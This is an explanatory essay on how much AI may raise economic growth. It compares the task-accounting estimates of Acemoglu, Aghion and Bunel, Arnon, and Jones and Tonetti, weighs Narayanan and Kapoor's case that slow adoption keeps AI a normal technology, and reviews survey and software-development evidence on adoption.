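Some economists see the Industrial Revolution as part of a much longer acceleration. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that this acceleration happens because more people have more ideas, better technology supports a larger population, and the larger population has still more ideas. If so, growth should speed up as the world economy gets larger. In 2020 David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE.

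A simple version is g = a × Y^b, where g is the growth rate, Y is world output, and a and b are positive constants. If b is 1, growth doubles whenever output doubles. An economy that took 100 years to double would then double again in 50 years, then in 25, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years. Davidson reports that the fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, but the data do show growth accelerating. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

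However, growth in the richest countries has not sped up since about 1900. Davidson attributes this to the feedback stopping around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. More output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more researchers in the same way.

Others see a few long periods with different growth rates and rare transitions between them. The economist Robin Hanson divides history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own roughly steady rate of growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only two breaks in British growth between 1600 and 1914, one between 1650 and 1700 and the other around 1830. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed Davidson's report, doubts that the data for ancient times are good enough to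 support a smooth curve.

The English evidence does not settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, but their margin of error includes the very slow growth that Kremer's data imply for 1200–1500. Their estimated growth rate rises in steps because their model allows exactly two changes in the average rate and fixes one at 1810, so the steps are not evidence against a smooth acceleration.

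Their results on population are more informative. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and the lower estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of output on population was therefore weak in England, and it is hard to see how it could have driven the acceleration there within a century or two, though even a weak effect could have mattered a great deal over several thousand years. The shift to coal fits the other view better, since an economy can end its dependence on land for energy only once.

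The choice between these views affects forecasts about AI. If growth speeds up whenever output can be turned into more workers and more ideas, the steady growth of the twentieth century was an interruption, and growth would by default accelerate again once output could buy more labour in the form of AI. If history instead consists of separate growth regimes, another transition would need its own cause, and past transitions are rare. Counting only the shifts to farming and industry, there have been two in roughly 10,000 years, which implies about a 2 percent chance per century. That is a crude starting point, because it rests on two cases and ignores anything specific to AI. A rare transition could still have a large effect, since the last one eventually raised world growth about tenfold.

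### What "as large as the Industrial Revolution" can mean

Someone who predicts that AI will be as large as the Industrial Revolution may be making any of three different forecasts, about the growth rate, living standards or the speed of the change.

Growth in British output per person rose from 0.2 percent a year in 1700–60 to 1.2 percent in 1830–70. This was about a sixfold rise, or one percentage point. A sixfold rise today would take growth from 2 to 12 percent a year, and output per person would double about every six years. A rise of one percentage point would take growth to 3 percent, as on path B. Both forecasts match the historical record, but they differ by nine percentage points a year.

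The growth rates in Broadberry and van Leeuwen and Broadberry imply that British living standards, measured by output per person, rose about fourteenfold between 1760 and 2018. At a steady 2 percent a year, output per person would rise by that much again in about 133 years. A forecast that AI will change living standards as much as the Industrial Revolution did therefore implies faster growth only if the gain comes on top of what would have happened anyway, or arrives sooner than it would have at the steady rate.

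By 1830, seventy years after the usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution, British output per person had risen by only about 30 percent. An economy growing at 2 percent a year achieves that in about 13 years. If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, growth would not clearly rise until the 2090s. Britain's fourteenfold rise over 258 years required average growth of about 1 percent a year. The same rise in a tenth of the time would require more than 10 percent a year.

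## Why would automating routine tasks raise productivity only once?

Automating a task gives a firm a one-time rise in output. If the firm used to spend 1,000 hours a year on invoices and now spends 600, it has 400 hours a year for other work. Its output stays higher in later years, but automating invoices won't raise it again unless the time they take falls further.

Economists who apply this reasoning to the whole economy have produced some of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. The best known is by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. By comparison, steam at its peak added about 0.4 points a year to British growth.

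### The rule behind the estimates

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For AI, it comes down to one multiplication:

gain in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

If preparing documents accounted for 5 percent of GDP and AI cut its cost by 20 percent, the economy could produce what it did before with 1 percent less labour and equipment. If the freed workers and machines did something equally valuable, total output would rise by about 1 percent.

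The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in the cost of a task also changes the task's share of GDP. It gives the change in the level of TFP, not in its growth rate. To get an annual figure, economists divide the gain by the number of years they expect it to take, usually ten. An estimate of "0.07 points a year" is therefore a one-off gain of 0.7 percent spread over a decade.

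Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and say that most studies of AI and growth use it. The published estimates they cite still range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. These figures are for labour productivity, which includes capital deepening, so even the lowest is above Acemoglu's figure for TFP.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) calculates the share of tasks affected and the cost saving, each from two other numbers. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula but changes three of the four inputs, and its result is almost ten times as large.

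| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Points added to annual growth | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Acemoglu starts with what economists call exposed tasks, those that AI could perform or greatly speed up. He takes their share of GDP, 19.9 percent, from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do.

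The second number adjusts for cost, since a firm will not automate a task if the software costs more than it saves. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and saves five minutes on a twenty-minute drafting task. The time saved is worth about $3.30, and setting up the tool and checking its work could easily cost more. Acemoglu uses a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would save American firms money in only 23 percent of the relevant tasks at the prices of the time. Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of GDP that AI affects, about 4.6 percent.

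Acemoglu estimates the labour saving by averaging the results of two experiments. Professionals who used ChatGPT for writing worked 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more cases in the first month. The average is 27 percent. Labour is 57 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, and the rest pays for things like offices and equipment, so the total saving is about 15 percent. Saving 15 percent on tasks that make up 4.6 percent of GDP is worth 0.7 percent of GDP.

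Acemoglu considers even this too high. The abstract of his April 2024 draft, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. The experiments mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller gains where the right decision depends on many details of the situation and is hard to check. A model can learn from thousands of solved customer complaints, but there is no comparable record of good decisions about which product a company should drop.

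### Changing the inputs

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France disagree with the estimate mainly about the share of tasks within AI's reach. They use a study that compares the abilities a job requires with what AI can do, instead of assessing one task at a time. It puts the share at about 60 percent in the United States. This change alone triples the estimate.

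The share of tasks worth automating rises as computing gets cheaper, so leaving it at 23 percent for ten years means assuming that the cost of AI will not fall at all. Computing costs have fallen by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years, according to Svanberg's projections. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 percent.

This estimate of the labour saving adds an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster. It also uses the customer service gain after several months, about 25 percent, instead of the 14 percent from the first month. The average of the three studies is 40 percent.

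With the lowest values that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, the formula gives 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's result. With the highest, it gives 1.24 points. They also make an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as computers did in the United States or electricity did in Europe. This gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, above their central estimate of 0.68.

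Their central estimate assumes that 60 percent of tasks account for a similar share of GDP. It also applies a 40 percent saving to a much wider set of tasks than the experiments covered. Researchers tend to test AI where they expect it to help, so the average saving probably falls as more tasks are included.

Some of the disagreement about exposure comes from different readings of the same study. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon follows Acemoglu's approach but puts exposure at 40 percent instead of 20. Both rely on Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do and gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where it could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. Acemoglu took that score to mean half the work and left the group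 out, because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon included the group and assumed that AI could do 70 percent of the work, the middle of the range. Arnon's reading is closer to the original definition, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

Other estimates that use different inputs are also higher than Acemoglu's. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to an abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on a Japanese economics blog. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated 1.8 points in January 2026. *AI Economics* explains that Anthropic makes no deduction for tasks that are not worth automating, since people who use Claude for a task have presumably decided it is worthwhile. The estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points once Anthropic's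 analysts allowed for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, but its adjusted range overlaps with the OECD economists'.

### Which inputs are out of date

Newer AI systems have made Acemoglu's exposure figure look too low. Eloundou and colleagues published their first assessment in 2023, when people mostly used language models to answer one question at a time. AI agents can carry out a series of steps on their own. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did better than any human on a two-hour programming exam that Anthropic wrote.

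The 23 percent figure for tasks worth automating is also out of date. It is based on prices from several years ago and covers image analysis, which is not what most people now use AI for.

The estimates of labour savings have held up better. Bengio and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments, with some results outside these ranges. Acemoglu's 27 percent is near the top of the workplace range. Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent is typical of controlled studies but higher than most workplaces have achieved. But experiments take a year or more to run and publish, so many of these results come from models that companies have since replaced.

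Combining Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs with Acemoglu's 27 percent gives about 0.46 points a year. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from the inputs that are now most out of date. Even by Acemoglu's method, 0.07 points looks too low as a central estimate.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a survey of Korean workers, reports that generative AI shortened the time people spent working, but that the time saved had almost no correlation with increases in their output. Under Hulten's theorem, a saved hour counts as a gain because someone can use it to produce something else. A worker who finishes a report by three o'clock instead of five and then relaxes is better off, but GDP does not rise. The researchers think employers could still turn the saved time into output by reorganising work and rewarding people for producing more. Until then,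 measured time savings will overstate the effect on the economy.

### A boost that fades

Arnon's projection shows the one-off gain year by year. He adds to Acemoglu's formula an adoption rate based on how quickly personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread at work. He also assumes that the technology improves, with the average labour saving rising from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades and the share of GDP that AI affects rising from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent.

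| Year | Points AI adds to annual TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 (peak) | about 0.2 |
| Late 2030s | about 0.1 |
| Long run | just under 0.04 |

Growth slows after 2032 because most firms have automated the tasks worth automating by then. TFP stays above the path without AI, by 1.5 percent in 2035, nearly 3 percent in 2055 and 3.7 percent in 2075. This is path A, the one-off gain, but the total is less than half the 10 percent in the earlier illustration.

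In this model, AI's contribution rises every year to 2032, mainly because a technology with a limited number of uses is spreading. An economist who looked only at those years might conclude that an acceleration had begun.

The small boost that remains, just under 0.04 points a year, is a true growth effect. It arises because AI makes several industries with faster productivity growth, such as software, a larger part of the economy, not because of further automation. For example, if productivity grows by 3 percent a year in one industry and 1 percent in the rest, and the faster industry expands from 20 to 22 percent of the economy, average growth rises by 0.04 points. This shift explains nearly all the increase in the level of TFP between 2055 and 2075.

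The projection depends moderately on how exposure is defined. When Arnon also counts tasks where AI could do less than half the work, at a reduced weight, the gain by 2075 rises from 3.7 to 4.4 percent. He leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation. Aghion and Bunel also call the boost from automating the production of goods and services transitory, and they too leave out the production of ideas. They expect AI to raise growth permanently through new ideas, but don't estimate by how much.

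### What if AI did some tasks for nothing?

The estimates so far assume cost savings of 15 to 40 percent, which may seem much too low to someone who expects AI to become far more capable. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) therefore considers an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and the rest of the economy stays as it is. Even then, output may rise modestly and then stop growing.

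The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.3 and the price of one task falls by 10 percent relative to another, people use about 3 percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, every task is essential, so a hospital with unlimited free software still needs nurses.

Jones and Tonetti use a standard production function for this situation. With the tasks sorted into two groups, it looks like this:

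Y^(−k) = a × X^(−k) + b × R^(−k), where k = (1−σ)/σ

Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks that machines take over, R is the output of all other tasks, and a and b are constants. In a competitive economy, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals s, the share of GDP that the automated tasks earn.

If X becomes infinite and k is positive, X^(−k) falls to zero and the first term disappears. What remains is the second term, which was a fraction 1−s of the original total. Solving for Y gives:

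new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay to labour, or about one third of GDP. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite software (s = 2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 | 38 |

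In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer, a figure that assumes σ is 0.5. He and Tonetti prefer 0.3, because most estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with machines are well below one. At 0.3, infinite software would add less than 1 percent. Infinite cognitive work would add just under a fifth, about as much as nine years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year.

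The gain grows without limit as σ approaches one. When σ equals one, the production function is the one from the first section, where inputs multiply each other. Each doubling of software then raises output by about 1.4 percent, no matter how much software there already is, so infinite software means infinite output. When σ is above one, tasks can replace each other even more easily, and an unlimited supply of one makes up for a shortage of any other. The argument for a modest gain therefore depends on σ being below one, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how far below.

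The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, which makes the gains look smaller than they could be. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could in principle become nurses, electricians or builders. If they and their equipment were as productive in the remaining tasks as the people and equipment already there, the exponent in the formula would become 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, infinite cognitive work would then raise output by nearly 80 percent instead of 19 percent. Retraining a third of the economy would take many years, and not everyone would do the new work equally well, so the true gain is probably somewhere between the two, and it would still be a one-off.

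The same reasoning shows why steady improvement at a fixed set of tasks raises output by less and less. Suppose the cost of software keeps halving, σ is 0.5 and the freed resources move to other work. The first halving raises output by about 1.2 percent, the second by about 0.8 percent and the third by about 0.6 percent. All later halvings together add only about 1.5 percent. As software gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of total spending, so each further halving saves less.

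### The premise of a fixed set of tasks

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that AI can do, or will be able to do within a certain period. The gain is one-off because the list is finite. If engineers keep adding tasks, each addition brings another one-off gain, and a long enough series of these gains is indistinguishable from faster growth.

How much AI adds to growth each year depends on how quickly it takes on new tasks. Acemoglu estimates that over ten years AI will affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP and raise TFP by 0.7 percent. If AI took on a new set of tasks of that size every year, with the same saving, it would add about 0.7 points to annual growth, ten times the rate he estimates. To add a full percentage point a year, as on path B, AI would have to take on tasks worth about 6.5 percent of GDP annually.

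At that pace, AI would reach every task in the economy in about 15 years. After that, growth could remain higher only if costs kept falling for tasks already automated, or if people found new things to produce. Falling costs would matter more by then, because no slow human tasks would be left to limit total output.

Past growth depended on a continual supply of newly automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after that year, even if machines had improved just as they did. The steady 2 percent growth in American incomes is therefore consistent with automating any given set of tasks raising productivity only once.

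Jones and Tonetti let the set of automated tasks grow when they study the long run, but they keep a fixed list of tasks that production requires. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, each of these is a new way of doing an old task. They chose this approach partly because it is simpler, and they think later research could usefully study new products that require new tasks.

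Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the fixed list of tasks, arguing that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. A machine built to weave cloth cannot also keep accounts, but a sufficiently general AI system could move to the next task without anyone inventing a new machine. The blogger expects AI to take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

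## Would slow adoption make even very capable AI a normal technology?

How quickly AI takes on new tasks depends on how organizations adopt it as well as on what it can do. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims must connect it to old records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that steps like these will spread AI's economic effects over decades, however capable AI becomes. A 20 percent productivity gain adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over ten years, but less than 0.5 points if it takes forty.

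Slow adoption alone would only delay the rise in growth. Suppose AI improved fast enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, but each improvement took twenty years to reach firms. Growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then run at 3 percent, which is path B starting twenty years late. Slow adoption would have a larger effect if it also made AI improve more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because developers need experience from real use to make AI better.

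### A speed limit at every stage

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, which are progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank conference, give an example of each stage and a way to measure its progress. The table's last column draws on both the slides and the essay.

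| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing is expensive |
| Applications | A code editor with AI | Trials with professionals | AI can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
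| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation; laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the stages that follow the development of methods. They doubt that AI research is as inventive as its output of papers suggests, but they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

"AI as Normal Technology" compares two systems that learned from their own experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, since better software lets them drive in more conditions and collect more data. That process has taken more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Agents that book travel or serve customers face a milder version of the same problem. Employees also never write down much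 of an organisation's knowledge, and many firms won't share private data with AI companies. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

Adoption lags further behind where mistakes can ruin lives. In an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to test. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before that happens.

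Organisations must also change how they work, as factory owners did during the forty years electricity took to raise productivity. Better technology doesn't always bring about that change. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and he does not attribute this to any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

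The guide also argues that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. Earlier software has already made much office work quick, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the steps that remain slow. In law and science, competition can offset the gain. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many documents, the court does not decide the case any sooner.

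This is why Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which suits a language model, and tests few of the skills that lawyers use with clients. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing matters more to the profession but is harder to grade, because good lawyers disagree about how to do it. Benchmark scores therefore tend to overstate how useful a system is, though they can still rise as systems become more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend trials with professionals instead, and these have found real but mostly moderate gains.

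AI should therefore change some kinds of work much sooner than others. Programming suits early adoption because mistakes usually do little harm, tests reveal many of them within minutes and few laws restrict the use of AI.

### What they say about AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. People would then spend more of their time deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it. They expect this to happen gradually. Once machines can do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to other tasks, including some that don't exist yet. What counts as "all economically valuable tasks" therefore keeps changing, and they see no single moment at which AI would become able to do them all.

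Narayanan and Kapoor describe the limits of their view in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement with forecasters who disagree with them. Those forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case.

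They make this concession because strong AGI would by definition be better than people at adjusting to automation. When software automates a task today, people move to other work and build new routines around the software. Slow adoption therefore keeps AI normal only while people still have to do most of the adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor think this period will last a long time, because they expect strong AGI to need extensive practice in the real world. They believe people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

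The two sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, and thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. High benchmark scores and ordinary economic growth in 2026 are therefore consistent with both views.

Some events would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view sooner. In the guide, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* says Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

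Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that agents can do more on their own. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and their co-authors reviewed Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code, the logs and a prompt that ran to thousands of lines, but said the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. An agent team with specialised roles and detailed instructions is still some way from an assistant that can take on any errand.

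The essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions test whether AI can far exceed human ability, and they provide little evidence about how fast an economy changes. According to the guide, a single new model, good or bad, should not change anyone's mind. The guide calls it puzzling that interest in the essay rose after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, since the essay had never predicted that AI would stop improving.

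### Could AI get around slow adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access to a technology is only the start of adoption. Anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT soon after it appeared, while a factory owner in 1900 needed a cable and a motor before using electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster. But almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

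The example also shows how quickly some obstacles can disappear. When GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Developers can change a product for all its users overnight, but they have much less influence over an employer's routines or a regulator's rules.

AI agents could do some of the work of adoption themselves, such as writing the code that links a new system to a company's records, drafting new procedures or training staff. A reader commenting on *AI as Normal Technology* asks what remains of the argument if AI removes the organisational bottlenecks that the argument relies on. The guide's general answer is that better AI cannot remove many of the limits, because they lie outside AI systems. That is convincing for a hospital, where a new tool may need regulatory approval and doctors are liable for mistakes, but less so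 for an online shop, whose owner can hand work to an agent without asking anyone. Agents would probably shorten adoption a great deal in lightly regulated businesses and much less elsewhere.

New firms could also take customers from slow ones. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) responds to an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that institutions adopt AI too slowly for it to cause a growth explosion. Schumpeterian displacement, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the process of new firms driving out old ones. A start-up that uses AI for most of its work has no old routines to change. Suppose such firms were twice as productive as the rest and took over another 2 percent of all hours worked each year. They would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth at first, even if no existing firm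 changed anything. The extra growth would end once they had replaced all the other firms, unless they kept improving.

Competition does not always favour the fastest adopter. The essay compares four self-driving car companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously careless. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety records contributed to these failures. This is a small sample from an industry in which accidents make headlines. In bookkeeping or advertising, a firm that moved quickly and made more mistakes might still win on price.

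AI companies are the least held back by slow adoption, since they can use new systems in their own research before anyone else has them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference from *AI 2027*, where AI becomes superintelligent inside a laboratory. Developers already use their own tools heavily, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

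Narayanan and Kapoor again reply that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems. This is easier to accept for deploying AI than for building it. A laboratory can run experiments on its own computers without customers, so it could improve its methods for years before most firms had adopted the previous version. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI system trained in a laboratory could quickly learn to run a warehouse or a law firm, or would need years of experience in each. If it learned quickly, the innovation and adoption stages would both be shorter.

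### Could the label fit any outcome?

Some critics accept much of the argument but object to the name. The opening post of *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path from today's systems to something very like AGI over the next few decades, and argues that "normal" would then be the wrong word. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants the points about benchmarks and adoption but rejects the idea that AI is only a tool. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees that the economic effects look normal so far but thinks the risks do not.

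Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the charge of vagueness. In the guide, they describe their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers consider "almost tautological." Its core idea is that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and that society can shape them at that stage. Almost any growth rate would fit this idea, because even growth of 30 percent a year would come from AI that people had put to use.

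The rest of this section tests the essay's claim about timing, which is much easier to test. If transformative effects take decades, AI should not triple the growth rate of a large economy by 2035. Such a rise would refute the timing claim even if every gain had come through products, adoption and reorganisation in the order the essay describes.

### How widely and how deeply people use AI

AI has spread much faster among individuals than among firms. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The guide notes that it had only about 200 million a year later and concludes that growth slowed sharply after the first rush of curious users. Growth then picked up. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population.

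The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. About 18 percent said they did in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, in answer to the same question. At that pace, reaching 80 percent would take about ten more years. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The survey also counts each firm once regardless of size, so the share of workers in firms that use AI can be quite different from the share of firms that use it.

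The two series differ partly because one counts people and the other counts firms. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user. A firm counts as a user if it has adopted AI for one small purpose, but not necessarily if its employees use ChatGPT without telling anyone. Neither series measures how much work people do with AI.

Hours of use are more informative. The essay cites an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25 percent more productive. On the same assumption, AI would have to assist with 40 percent of work hours to raise productivity by 10 percent, the whole gain on path A. Use at work has grown in the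 two years since the survey.

Even when most people in a profession say they use AI, they may use it only for minor tasks. Most American doctors said they used AI in a survey by the American Medical Association, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people adopt AI first where mistakes matter least. It is less clear whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that generative AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers did, once you count hours of use and allow for the high price of early computers.

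### From more code to more software

If AI's effects are slow even in programming, they are unlikely to be fast in medicine or construction. Programming also leaves detailed records, so researchers can see how much of the extra work reaches users.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of pull requests its engineers completed. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests completed per developer was 2.09 times what it had been before the target.

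An organisation can therefore change quickly when its managers insist. The company reached its goal in less than a year, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. It was already keen on AI, though, so other companies might move more slowly. The study also compares one company with its own past, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the tools and the target. Engineers who know that managers are counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones, so twice as many pull requests does not mean twice as much useful software. The next obstacle, mentioned in the study's title, is the time people need to review the code.

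Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra work further. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and data on which AI tools each developer used. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete whole assignments on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

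| Measure of output | Level after adoption (without the tools = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote over seventeen times as much code and made 180 percent more commits, the usual measure of coding activity, but released only 30 percent more software.

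The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI. These steps make the estimates more credible than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the study was not an experiment. A developer may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, in which case some of the extra activity would have happened anyway. This bias would have to inflate commits far more than releases to explain why commits rose six times as much.

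Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps released since mid-2025 has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. At least in the app market, start-ups that use AI to enter quickly may still struggle to win customers.

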